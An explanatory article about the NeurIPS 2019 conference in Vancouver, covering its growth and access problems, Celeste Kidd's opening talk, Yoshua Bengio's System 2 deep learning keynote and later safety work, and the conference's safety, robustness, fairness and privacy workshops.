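# NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver: its size, Bengio's keynote, and its safety and fairness workshops

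## What was NeurIPS 2019, and how large had it become?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is an annual meeting on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It began in 1987 as a meeting for researchers studying biological and artificial neural networks. The two fields later diverged, and most of the papers presented came to be about machine learning, AI and statistics. The thirty-third meeting took place in Vancouver, Canada, from 8 to 14 December 2019. About 13,000 people registered, more than for any previous NeurIPS.

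Accounts of the 2019 meeting often also describe safety as a growing part of the programme. To check that, readers need to know what the parts of the programme were for and what researchers then meant by "safety".

### How the week worked

*Impressions from NeurIPS 2019 in Vancouver* (Coadou and Ishida, 2020), a talk for a French physics workshop, describes the timetable. Sponsors gave talks and demonstrations at an expo on Sunday. Monday had nine tutorials, which are long lectures that introduce a subject to people from other subfields. The main conference, where authors present peer-reviewed papers, ran from Tuesday to Thursday. Each of those days had two invited talks, four parallel tracks of short talks, and two poster sessions, where authors stand beside printed summaries of their papers and discuss them with attendees. Yoshua Bengio's keynote on extending deep learning to deliberate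 reasoning was one of the invited talks. Workshops filled Friday and Saturday.

A workshop is a one-day meeting on one subject, with its own organisers and usually without formal proceedings. Packt Hub, a technology news site, described the NeurIPS workshops as mainly for work in progress and future directions, so they are a good place to see where a field is heading. Main-conference papers report finished work, but a workshop needs only a group of researchers who think a subject deserves a day and can find speakers for it. A new concern can therefore draw a workshop audience well before it appears in many conference papers. Ethics was in roughly that position. According to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, a yearly statistical survey of the field, the researchers Prates, Avelar and Lamb searched 110,108 papers from leading AI and robotics venues for ethics-related words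 and found that the share containing them was rising fast but still small.

The list of workshops is no neutral sample, though. Four chairs picked 51 from 111 proposals, down from 140 proposals the year before, and they weighed the excitement of the topic, the quality of the speakers and diversity along with the problem itself. A subject's presence on the list therefore reflects the chairs' judgement as well as demand. (For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops out of 477 submissions.)

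The terms robustness, fairness and privacy recur in the 2019 programme in discussions of how a system that scores well in tests can still do damage. *Robustness* meant performing acceptably despite noise, deliberate attack or distribution shift, which is a difference between the data developers use to train a model and the data it receives in use. The best-known attack was the adversarial example, an input changed slightly, on purpose, to make the model get it wrong. *Fairness*, or algorithmic fairness, was the study of how a model's errors and benefits fall on different groups or individuals, and how to constrain them. *Privacy* meant limiting what a trained model or a published statistic reveals about the people whose data went into it, and finding ways to train without gathering the raw data in one place.

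*Safety* was the loosest of the four terms. Most often it meant preventing accidents, such as a robot breaking things while it learns by trial and error or because its designers specified the wrong goal. A smaller group of researchers, who had far more capable future systems in mind, also used it for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Whether a paper on adversarial examples counted as safety work depended on who was classifying it.

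### Papers and people

Reported acceptance rates range from 15.5% to 21.6%, although the reports agree that about 1,400 papers were accepted (the exact number is 1,428). The rates differ because the submissions can be counted before or after "filtering". Coadou and Ishida give 9,185 papers before it and 6,743 after. The accepted papers are 15.5% of the first figure and 21.2% of the second. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), which the conference's programme chairs co-wrote, uses 6,743 and gives the rate as 21.1%.

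Some published figures mix the two. AIhub's *NeurIPS continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019) gives 15.5% alongside a count of 6,614 submissions, which cannot be right, since 15.5% of 6,614 is about 1,025 papers. Synced's *NeurIPS 2019* (2019) gives 21.6% alongside 6,743 submissions, but that percentage fits 6,614.

Packt Hub reported that the organisers required a full abstract a week before the paper that year, so many of the missing 2,442 submissions may be abstracts that were never followed by a paper. If so, the lower acceptance rate treats a good deal of work that no reviewer read as rejected, and "about 21%" better describes how hard it was to get in.

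Neither percentage is a very good guide to the merit of a single paper. In 2014 the programme chairs sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate groups of reviewers. According to Pineau and colleagues, the groups disagreed on 57% of the accepted list at an acceptance rate of 22.5%. Reviewers' workload had grown a great deal since then. Submissions rose 39% in 2019 alone, from 4,856 (Synced's figure of 49% does not fit the counts), and 4,543 reviewers wrote more than 20,000 reviews. Hanna Wallach, the general chair, calculated that one person would have to read 43 pages a day for a year to get through it all. Of the accepted papers, 36 received full talks, 164 received five-minute talks, and the other 1,228 appeared only as posters.

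The official attendance figure for NeurIPS 2019 is 13,000. Hauert (2019), in *Watch the invited talks (and much more) from #NeurIPS2019*, reported 16,000 participants while the meeting was still under way, but no other count is close to that.

The sources disagree more about 2018. danieltakeshi (2019), the blog of a robotics researcher who attended in 2019, gives "over 10,000", from that year's opening video. VentureBeat (2019) reports 9,000 tickets, and Synced (2018) "almost 9,000" attendees. AI Index (2019) forecast 13,500 people for 2019, a rise of 41%, which implies about 9,600 in 2018. The official fact sheet from NeurIPS (2020) lists 8,648 for the main conference, workshops and tutorials together, and the organisers repeated that number in later years. It is the only exact count, so it is the best one to use. By that count, attendance grew by about 50% from 2018 to 2019, more than the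 40% VentureBeat reported.

I would not read that jump as a 50% rise in interest. -

Tickets sold out in both years, so the two counts reflect capacity more than demand, and attendance had risen only 8% between 2017 and 2018. The growth is clearer over a longer period, with 1,676 people attending in 2012 and 3,852 in 2015. In 2019, the next largest AI conference, the computer vision meeting CVPR, drew about 9,227. NeurIPS has since far exceeded its 2019 record, with 19,756 registrations reported by NeurIPS (2024) and about 26,382 by NeurIPS (2025).

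### Who could get in

According to Synced's *NIPS Tickets Sell Out in Less Than 12 Minutes* (2018), tickets for the 2018 main conference sold out in 11 minutes 38 seconds, and tickets for tutorials and workshops sold out in about half an hour. The organisers held a lottery for 2019 instead. About 15,000 people entered it, according to danieltakeshi, while contributors to the programme had reserved tickets. Winners still had to buy their tickets, which cost $350 for the main conference, $250 for the workshops and $150 for the tutorials. A long waiting list remained, but the organisers judged the lottery a success.

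As in 2018, Canadian immigration officials refused visas to researchers from parts of Africa and Asia. Katherine Heller, the diversity and inclusion chair, told attendees that Canada had by then approved 158 visas, with 14 still in progress and 5 refused. VentureBeat described the 158 as reversals of earlier refusals, and Heller credited the approvals to pressure on the Canadian government from the AI community. The organisers also flew in seven researchers from Nigeria and Uganda at the last moment. Even so, some posters hung beside a sign saying that the presenter's visa had come too late.

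For people who could not travel, the organisers streamed and recorded the talks and supported 79 local meetups in over 35 countries, including 28 meetups in Africa and 21 in Europe. People at the meetups, which were new that year, could watch the talks together but missed the poster hall, which many attendees considered the most valuable part of the week.

Crowding was worst in the poster hall, which at one point filled up and closed to newcomers. danieltakeshi spoke to four or five presenters in a session and spent much of the remaining time apologising to people he had bumped into. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student used to robotics conferences of about 400 people, described both benefits and drawbacks of the conference's size in The Gradient (2019). He came across papers from other subfields that he would never have found otherwise, but often could not talk to the authors he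 most wanted to meet. He also worried that more submissions made reviewing more uneven, and cited complaints that ethically doubtful papers had been accepted, including one on reconstructing faces from voices. His suggestions included admitting mostly people with papers to present, spreading the posters over several rooms, and letting reviewers flag papers on ethical grounds. The conference later adopted ethics review, and in 2024 it had 377 ethics reviewers and 958 flagged submissions.

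At a town hall on the Thursday, Terrence Sejnowski, president of the NeurIPS Foundation, proposed "a bunch of satellite meetings" in place of one big one. Another option was a larger venue, in a city such as New Orleans or San Diego, which might make the lottery unnecessary. NeurIPS has since done both. It met in New Orleans in 2022 and 2023, and in San Diego and Mexico City in 2025, and it has spread the 2026 meeting over Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. These measures let more people attend, but they do little to make it easier to talk at a crowded poster, and separate sites keep apart people who might have met. They have not ended the rationing either. The lottery was back in 2024, and NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place per accepted main-track paper and leaves the co-authors to register with the general public.

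### Affinity groups, sponsors and the opening talk

The conference had also been trying to repair its reputation among women. *Sexual Harassment Issues Highlighted at a Leading A.I. Conference* (Kahn, 2019) recounts that a well-known researcher joked publicly about sexual assault at the 2017 meeting, and that many attendees who answered a later survey reported harassment. In 2018 the organisers adopted a conduct policy and dropped the abbreviation NIPS, which had invited sexist jokes.

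By 2019 seven affinity groups took part, one each for women and for Black, Latino, queer, disabled, Jewish and Muslim researchers, with names such as Queer in AI and Muslims in ML. Four of the groups ran workshops, and all seven shared a poster session on Monday night. The organisers also provided sign-language interpreters and childcare, which filled up. danieltakeshi, who used the interpreters, found that they worked well even in the crowd, but thought the captions on the recorded talks were nearly unusable.

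The sponsors' hall was noticeably smaller than before, as were the Facebook, Google and IBM booths. Sejnowski told AIhub that the board had worried for a couple of years about sponsors' influence on what was meant to be an academic conference. The organisers added evening socials so that students without an invitation to a company party had somewhere to go. It would have been harder to do without the sponsors' money, which made up $3.7 million of the 2019 budget of around $9 million (NeurIPS, 2020).

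Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the opening talk, *How to Know* (2019). In the abstract, Kidd (2019) starts from the fact that the world holds far more information than anyone can take in, so people have to select from it through attention, curiosity and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). According to the Jacobs Foundation, which gave Kidd a fellowship, Kidd's work shows that even infants choose information by its expected usefulness and become certain with feedback. What people already know then shapes what they are curious about next.

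That process can leave people certain without good reason. In *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs*, a Berkeley thesis with Kidd on its committee, Martí (2021) argues that feeling certain often misleads people and leaves them open to false information. Kidd drew a conclusion for her audience, who build the systems that choose what people see online. "There's no such thing as a neutral platform," she told them, as quoted in *The AI Community Needs to Take Responsibility for its Technology and its Actions*. The laboratory work is about how individuals learn, often using eye-tracking and touchscreens, so applying it to online platforms is plausible but goes beyond the findings.

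At the end of her talk, Kidd turned to #MeToo, the movement of people speaking publicly about sexual harassment and assault. She had left the University of Rochester in 2018, after she and eight others accused it of mishandling their complaints about a professor. Some men in the field now said they were afraid to mentor women, in case an innocent misstep ended their careers. Kidd told them they had been misled. She said that in the vast majority of cases women complain only after egregious misconduct, and that they risk retaliation when they do. She also warned against believing a man who answers a serious accusation by apologising for something minor, since that makes the accuser look unreasonable. She said men who were not "deeply doing wrong" were probably safe, and should keep working with and mentoring women. Kahn reports no figures for the claim about complaints, but it fitted the subject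 of the talk because Kidd was describing a belief people had formed from a partial set of stories. The audience gave her a standing ovation, which is rare at an academic conference.

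## What did Yoshua Bengio argue in his keynote, and how has it held up?

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping to develop deep learning, machine learning with many-layered neural networks. In his keynote on 11 December 2019, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), he argued that the field had learned to imitate only one of two kinds of human thinking. He thought it could learn to imitate the other without giving up neural networks.

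The two kinds of thinking come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious, and people can't explain in words how they do it. System 2 is slow, sequential and conscious, and people can talk through the steps. In Bengio's example, a driver can chat with a passenger on a familiar road home, but in a strange city has to watch every corner, read the signs and ask the passenger to be quiet. Adding 34 and 56 in your head is also a System 2 task, as are planning and programming. Deep learning in 2019 was good at System 1 tasks such as recognising images.

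Bengio said some people thought bigger models would be enough to close the gap between machines and people, a view he summed up as "just get a bigger brain" (TechTalks, *System 2 deep learning*, 2019). He was "not quite of this opinion". He said machines needed far more data than people to learn a new task, relied on humans for labels, and still made stupid mistakes. He thought something qualitative was missing, though he didn't claim that larger models would stop improving.

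### Learning when the world changes

Machine learning theory usually assumes that the training data and the test data are independent draws from the same distribution. Without an assumption like this, there is no reason to expect a function that fits one dataset to work on another. Practitioners often shuffle their data to make the assumption true. Bengio objected by quoting the researcher Léon Bottou. *NeurIPS 2019 Notes* (Abel, 2019) records the line as "Nature does not shuffle the data, we shouldn't". Shuffling hides how the data changed over time or between places, and a learner could use that information to prepare for the next change.

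An agent, a system that acts in an environment, can't rely for long on the assumption that new data will resemble its training data. It moves to new places, other agents react to it, and its sensors and goals change. It therefore needs out-of-distribution generalisation, or good performance on data that differ systematically from the training data.

Bengio was especially interested in cases where a learner has to combine familiar concepts in a way that never occurs in training. One of his slides gives the example of escaping from a car by smashing the window with a headrest. Models of the time were bad at this. At a workshop three days later, Bengio (2019) showed results from CLOSURE in *Towards Compositional Understanding of the World by Agent-Based Deep Learning*. CLOSURE is a set of seven tests made up of questions about pictures of simple objects. The models had been trained on phrases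 like "the same size as the gray cylinder" and on questions that compare two objects, but they often failed when a question combined the two. Models that learned the whole task in one piece struggled on six of the seven tests. Modularity alone did not solve the problem, since one type of network built from separate modules did badly even when the researchers connected the modules correctly for each question.

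Bengio proposed replacing the usual assumption with the assumption that changes in the data come from interventions on a few causes or mechanisms. He reasoned that an action happens at one place and time, so it directly affects only a small part of the world. Putting on sunglasses changes nearly every signal reaching the retina, but a model with a variable for "wearing sunglasses" has to change only that value, so it should need very few examples to adjust.

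This works only if the learner has found the right variables, because at the level of pixels everything changes at once. The assumption also fits a single action better than it fits many agents acting together, a situation Bengio gave as one reason for needing the assumption.

### Attention and the consciousness prior

The first ingredient, attention, already existed. An attention mechanism scores every element in a set, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average. The weights vary smoothly, so ordinary training can adjust them to favor the relevant elements. Bengio's group had used attention for translation around 2014, so that a network choosing the next English word could give more weight to the relevant French ones. By 2019 the best language systems, called transformers, depended on it. Bengio pointed out that each element can carry a key, a kind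 of name, along with its value. Later parts of the network can then use the key to identify what they have received, which gives them something like the variables in a computer program.

Bengio connected attention to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from cognitive science in which a few items pass through a bottleneck and the brain then broadcasts them widely. He had already turned this idea into a machine learning prior, an assumption that a learner starts with before it sees data, in *The Consciousness Prior* (2017). The model keeps a large "unconscious" state, and attention selects a tiny "conscious" state from it.

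Such a small selection is useful only if a few variables are enough to say something reliable about the world. Bengio therefore assumed that the joint probability of all the high-level variables, the sort that words name, has this form:

P(S) = (1/Z) × f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … × fₘ(Sₘ)

Here S is the full set of variables and each Sₖ is a small subset of it. The factor fₖ is large when the values in its subset fit together, and Z scales the result so the probabilities add up to one. Any distribution can take this form if a factor may include every variable, so the real claim is that the subsets are small. *The Consciousness Prior*, a reader's summary by blumx116 (2020), applies the formula only to the conscious state, but in the talk Bengio applied it to all the high-level variables.

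The statement "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" involves only a few variables and is nearly always true. It is hard to find a similar rule for pixels, such as one that accurately predicts a pixel from four others. A network that has to satisfy the prior must therefore move from pixels towards concepts. Bengio also disagreed with researchers who wanted a model's high-level variables to be statistically independent, since balls and hands plainly aren't. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), which Bengio co-wrote, adds the computational argument that, with small factors, each step of reasoning has to bring only a few variables into agreement.

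The evidence for this was thin. The 2017 paper was a proposal without experiments, and blumx116, who liked the idea, couldn't see what to build on top of the selected elements. The ball example also relies on unstated conditions, such as nobody catching the ball, the ball not being tied to a string, and the speaker not being in orbit. Listeners fill in such conditions without noticing, so a short sentence may depend on many more variables than it mentions.

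### Telling cause from effect by speed of relearning

Bengio's assumption about local changes led to a testable method. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) asked how a learner could find out whether A causes B or B causes A.

Suppose A is how hard it is raining and B is how many umbrellas are open, each on a scale with ten values. A model can store P(A) and P(B|A), which follows the causal order, or P(B) and P(A|B), which reverses it. A list of ten probabilities has nine free parameters, because the probabilities must add up to one. A conditional table has ten such lists, so it has 90. Each model therefore has 99 free parameters, and both fit the original data equally well.

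Now the climate gets drier and nothing else changes. People still respond to a given amount of rain as they did before, so P(B|A) stays the same and the causal model has to relearn only the nine parameters of P(A). The reversed model has to relearn all 99 of its parameters, because fewer umbrellas are open, which changes P(B), and a given number of umbrellas now points to lighter rain, which changes P(A|B). With N values, the causal model has to relearn N − 1 parameters and the reversed model N² − 1.

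In 10,000 simulated runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples and closed once both models had seen enough data. Bengio and colleagues then used the gap as a training signal. Their program first gives each direction a probability of one half. After each change, it compares how well the two models predicted the new data while adapting. It then moves γ, the log-odds that A causes B, in proportion to σ(γ + Δ) − σ(γ), where Δ is the causal model's lead in log-likelihood and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The probability of the correct direction approached one within 500 rounds.

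They also had a program recover A and B from scrambled observations, although the scrambling was only a rotation by one unknown angle. They accurately described their results as covering "very simple bivariate settings".

The parameter count suggests that the causal model will adapt faster, but doesn't prove that it always will. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues noted in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) that the standard guarantees for this kind of training typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many need updating. When the cause changes, the squared distance is at least N times larger for the reversed model, so the rain example still holds.

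But if a city hands out umbrellas at random, whatever the weather, the change is to the effect. The causal model must then relearn 90 parameters, slightly fewer than the reversed model's 99. Le Priol and colleagues nevertheless found settings where the reversed model adapted systematically faster, "falsifying the initial hypothesis". In one set of simulations, the causal model still adapted faster on average over an even mix of changes to causes and effects. In another, its advantage was slight when the cause changed and absent when the effect did. Speed of adaptation is therefore a useful clue when causes change, but the method is meant for learners who don't know what changed. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) objected, more practically, that measuring adaptation takes a lot of time, and proposed comparing the models' errors on the new data directly.

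### A network made of modules

The last ingredient was a new design for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep an internal state. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) splits that state among several small modules. At each step, an attention mechanism scores how relevant the input is to each module, and only the highest-scoring modules update. These active modules then use attention to read from the others. The researchers hoped each module would specialise in one process, so that a change in one part of the world would leave most of the network intact.

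In a copying task, a network reads some characters, waits through a run of blanks and then reproduces the characters. The modular network was trained with 50 blanks and tested with 200, and its error stayed at 0.00. The LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had an error of 3.56 or 4.32 depending on its size. The modular network's advantage over other models was smaller, since a transformer had an error of 0.54 and another memory network only 0.13.

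The results on handwritten digits were less steady. The networks learned from images of 14 × 14 pixels, which they read one pixel at a time, and then classified larger ones. The table gives the percentage they got right.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Modular, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Modular, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
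| LSTM (larger version) | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules, the design beat the transformer by about 22 points on the 19 × 19 images. With five, it did worse than all but one of the six networks that Goyal and colleagues used for comparison. If the gain came from letting fewer modules update, five active modules should have done better than six, but they did much worse. Bengio told the audience that the design led to better out-of-distribution generalisation and helped on most Atari games when it replaced an LSTM. Both statements match the paper, but the digit results show that performance could depend heavily on the number of active modules.

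### The debate with Gary Marcus

Variables, reusable rules and step-by-step reasoning closely resemble symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write rules that a program applies to symbols. Bengio wanted its strengths, including breaking knowledge into small exchangeable pieces. But he thought it learned poorly at scale, handled uncertainty badly, lacked grounding in perception and searched through too many possibilities. In his plan, a trained System 1 would guide the search by suggesting what to think about next.

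An audience member asked Bengio how far he would go in combining the two approaches. According to Coconote's automatic transcript of the recording, *Exploration of System 2 Recognition in Artificial Intelligence*, he replied that people were trying to "paste" logic tools on top of neural networks and that "I don't think this will work". He wanted neural networks to do the logical reasoning themselves.

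Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, debated Bengio in Montreal on 23 December. Marcus framed the question as whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for artificial general intelligence (Synced, *The Debate of the Next Decade*, 2020). He thought they weren't, and that AI also needed explicit operations on symbols. His evidence included GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which could continue a story about soldiers in a bar quite plausibly. But Marcus (2020) called its representations "thin and unreliable" because they often failed under closer inspection.

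Accounts of the debate differ on how much Bengio and Marcus disagreed. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reported common ground on hybrid systems and disagreement over terminology and history. Marcus later wrote in Noema that Bengio had explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation. That account is closer to what Bengio had said in Vancouver. The word "hybrid" probably hides the disagreement, since it can mean either a neural network joined to a logic program or a neural network that has learned to reason.

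The argument over terminology mattered because a broad definition of deep learning would make Bengio's prediction very hard to refute. Marcus told MIT Technology Review that Bengio had described deep learning's only commitment as being neurologically based. By that definition, almost any successful system containing a neural network would count as a win for deep learning.

### What later systems took from the programme

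Scaling achieved more than Bengio's talk suggested it would. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and partly addressed two of his complaints. It could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining, and it needed far fewer human labels because it had learned mostly by predicting text.

Making language models larger was not enough to make them reason well. Researchers found that models solved harder problems when they wrote out intermediate steps. From 2024, developers trained models to do this at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026, such models were carrying out long programming jobs and proving new theorems, tasks that clearly fit Bengio's description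 of System 2.

Bengio was right that deep learning could be extended to System 2 tasks, but the extension that worked was much simpler than his. Attention was essential, but it was already standard in 2019. Written reasoning is slow, sequential and verbal, like his System 2, and the trained network selects each next step, much as he wanted System 1 to guide a search. But a transformer can attend to thousands of earlier words at once, so it has nothing like the tiny conscious state he proposed. Leading developers have not reported building their models on sparse factor graphs, causal discovery through relearning, or Recurrent Independent Mechanisms. Many large models do activate only some of their parts for each word, but that technique predates his talk and is mainly meant to save computation.

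His point about changing data has lasted better. Huge training sets make fewer situations unfamiliar, but that doesn't mean models cope well with the ones that remain. Learning continuously from new experience is also still a research problem. Yejin Choi, who researches this problem and criticises the reliance on scaling, discussed the next phase of AI with Bengio at Davos, in a session covered by Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*.

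Marcus still argues for hybrids. Zuckerman (2025) reports in *Govern or Be Governed* that he supports them with Kahneman's distinction, which Bengio had also used. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that AI companies have quietly added symbolic methods to products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He has a point, because models that run code and check proofs do rely on symbolic programs. But a neural network usually decides what to write and when to run it, so these products fit Bengio's plan at least as well as Marcus's.

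### Bengio's turn to safety

The slides don't discuss dangers from AI, and the recording adds very little on the subject. Bengio mentioned rare events with severe consequences as one reason to care about changing data. When asked about the moral implications of building machines that may be conscious, he replied that he had covered only the "easy problem" of consciousness, meaning what it does, and that subjective experience deserved much more work.

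His priorities changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when he concluded that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In February 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. It could also check other systems by estimating whether their proposed actions would cause harm. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, and he was still working on it when he spoke at Davos in early 2026.

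Scientist AI keeps much of the 2019 programme, including models of how the world works, causal explanation and careful handling of uncertainty, but the system is no longer an agent. In Vancouver, Bengio wanted machines that act in the world to gain knowledge, whereas he now sees capable machines with goals as the main danger. It may be hard to keep prediction separate from agency, because anyone with access to a system that predicts the results of actions could write a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that best serves some goal and then carries out that action.

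## What did the safety, robustness, fairness and privacy workshops cover?

The workshops began two days after Bengio's keynote, and some addressed his concern about systems that encounter unfamiliar conditions. Eight of the 51 were mainly about safety, robustness, fairness or privacy. The questions in this table paraphrase the organisers' descriptions in NeurIPS's *Workshops* (2019).

| Workshop | December | Question |
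|---|---|---|
| Safety and Robustness in Decision-making | Fri 13 | How can systems that make decisions stay safe despite noise, change and wrong models? |
| Robust AI in Financial Services | Fri 13 | How can lenders make models fair, explainable, private and hard to defraud? |
| Human-Centric Machine Learning | Fri 13 | How can researchers reduce the harms of big data technologies and increase the benefits? |
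| Minding the Gap: Between Fairness and Ethics | Fri 13 | How can researchers in fairness, ethics and safety understand one another? |
| Federated Learning for Data Privacy and Confidentiality | Fri 13 | How can many parties train one model without pooling their data? |
| Machine Learning with Guarantees | Sat 14 | What can researchers prove about a model's accuracy, fairness, privacy and resistance to attack? |
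| Fair ML in Healthcare | Sat 14 | Which fairness problems are specific to medicine? |
| Privacy in Machine Learning | Sat 14 | Which privacy techniques work, and how do organisations deploy them? |

The date for Human-Centric Machine Learning is inferred from its place in the official list, between two Friday workshops. Workshops ran from 8:00 to 6:00 on both days, according to NeurIPS's *VANCOUVER 2019* (2019), so the five on Friday overlapped, as did the three on Saturday. People interested in privacy could attend both the federated learning workshop and Privacy in Machine Learning, which NeurIPS (2019) scheduled for the following day, Saturday. But the safety workshop overlapped with Minding the Gap, where fairness and safety researchers talked to each other, so people had to choose between them.

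A looser count would include more than eight workshops. For example, a day-long workshop on machine learning in developing countries was devoted to risks, including companies trying out new technology in countries with little regulation.

Fairness also raised different problems in different fields. For the finance workshop, NeurIPS (2019) invited papers on auditing the "disparate impact" of lending, where a neutral-looking rule turns down far more people from one group. Treating everyone alike is at least a natural starting point for loans, but it is a poor one in medicine because, as Fair ML for Health's *Call for Papers* (2019) points out, patients who differ in race or gender may need different care, such as different doses.

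### Judging decisions before making them

NeurIPS (2019) published abstracts for nine invited talks at the Safety and Robustness in Decision-making workshop. Most were about systems that make a series of decisions, such as cars, robots and treatment rules. Testing a new rule on patients or in traffic could hurt someone, so researchers use off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform.

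Suppose doctors have treated 10,000 patients and picked one of two drugs at random at each visit. A hospital wants to know how those patients would have done under a rule that chooses the drug from the patient's condition. The simplest method keeps the patients whose drugs happen to match the rule, and gives them extra weight to stand in for the others. The weight of a record with T visits is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

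Here sₜ is the patient's condition at visit t and aₜ is the drug the patient got. The new rule would choose that drug with probability π, and the doctors chose it with probability b. Each ratio is 2 if the drug matches the rule and 0 if it doesn't. After one visit, about 5,000 patients match, each with a weight of 2. After ten visits, only about ten still match, each with a weight of 1,024, so a couple of unusual recoveries could change the answer completely. After twenty visits, probably no patients would match.

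Researchers call this the curse of horizon. A speaker from Cornell University explained that they can avoid it when a patient's current condition contains everything relevant to what happens next. No patient then has to have followed the new rule throughout, because an analyst can combine visits from different patients, provided the data include enough examples of the situations the rule would lead to. The speaker worked out the smallest possible error in this setting, showed that standard methods have larger errors, and presented a method that achieves the minimum. When the sequence of decisions has no end, some problems remain intractable with any method.

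That condition is hard to meet in medicine, where a doctor may react to something that never enters the record, such as how ill a patient looks. A Harvard speaker proposed bringing in human experts. The software would offer them several rules that can't be distinguished using the data, and the experts would choose among them. They could also check whatever makes an estimate fragile, which in the example above might mean reading the ten records that decide it.

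Distributionally robust optimisation deals with another problem, which is that a decision can look good only because of the sample. It picks the decision x with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution Q in a set U of distributions close to the data:

minimise over x: max over Q in U of E_Q[cost(x, ξ)]

The symbol ξ stands for whatever the decision-maker can't predict, such as traffic. Suppose a motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, while a back road always takes 28. If a tenth of past trips hit a jam, the motorway averages 24 minutes and looks faster. A cautious planner might allow for jams on up to 22% of trips. The motorway's average could then be as high as 28.8 minutes, so the planner takes the back road.

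The planner still has to choose U. A speaker from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, looked for the least pessimistic method that limits the risk of disappointment, which occurs when the true expected cost is higher than predicted. The speaker proved that the best U contains every distribution Q within a fixed relative entropy of the observed frequencies P. Relative entropy is the sum of P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)) over all outcomes i. The 22% in the example corresponds to a limit of about 0.05.

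The proof relies on the same-distribution assumption that Bengio criticised, so it covers the risk that a small sample is unrepresentative by chance, but not distribution shift. A planner can make U larger to allow for a changing world, but has to guess how much larger.

### Unknown goals, and the posters on alignment

Both methods need someone to score the outcomes. Scott Niekum of the University of Texas at Austin discussed what to do when no one has specified how to score them. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Recordings of a person loading a dishwasher don't tell a robot what the person cares about, since the same movements might come from wanting to be quick, protect the glasses or fill every rack. Any guarantee that the robot will do nearly as well as the person therefore has to hold for all the likely explanations.

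According to the abstract of Niekum's *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, very little work existed on this problem. Niekum presented a theory of safe imitation learning, a way to infer rewards without a model of the environment, and more efficient off-policy evaluation. The abstract describes the result as "a significant step" towards robots that learn safely from modest amounts of real data. Guarantees of this kind are limited by the list of explanations, since a goal missing from the list can't affect the calculation.

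This was the invited talk closest to AI alignment. The schedule in Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues' *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* also lists about 80 poster presenters but not their posters. At least four of them worked on alignment problems around that time. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind studied side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to. Carroll Wainwright built SafeLife, a game-like environment for testing whether agents avoid such damage. Daniel Brown worked with Niekum on inferring goals from demonstrations. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had worked on inferring people's preferences from the state in which they leave their surroundings.

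Other talks at the workshop treated safety as preventing accidents. A Stanford speaker described a self-driving system that predicts how human drivers will react and calculates which situations could lead to an unavoidable collision, so that it stays safe if the prediction is wrong. The team had tested it on a full-size vehicle. A speaker from the Technion in Israel described a robot that generates pictures of each step before moving a rope, so that a person can look at the plan and intervene.

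### Disagreements about words and values

The organisers of Minding the Gap argued in the abstract for SlidesLive's *Opening Remarks* (2019) that researchers in fairness, ethics and safety often misunderstood one another. They said the three groups have overlapping concerns but draw on different disciplines, including applied mathematics, philosophy, law and the social sciences. The groups use the same words differently and describe different problems, which makes it hard for engineers and policymakers to see what the harms are and how to address them.

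The abstract cites "linguistic slippage" as a cause without giving an example, but the NeurIPS programme used "robust" inconsistently. The organisers of Safety and Robustness in Decision-making used "robustness" in the usual sense, while the finance organisers also put fairness, explainability and privacy under the heading "Robust AI".

The organisers wanted panels that mixed technical and non-technical researchers, and real cases instead of "toy" problems. Their example of a toy problem in ethics was the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five). For safety, it was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can into paperclips. For fairness, they named risk scoring, an odd choice because American courts were already using risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions. They may have meant the simplified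 versions that researchers studied.

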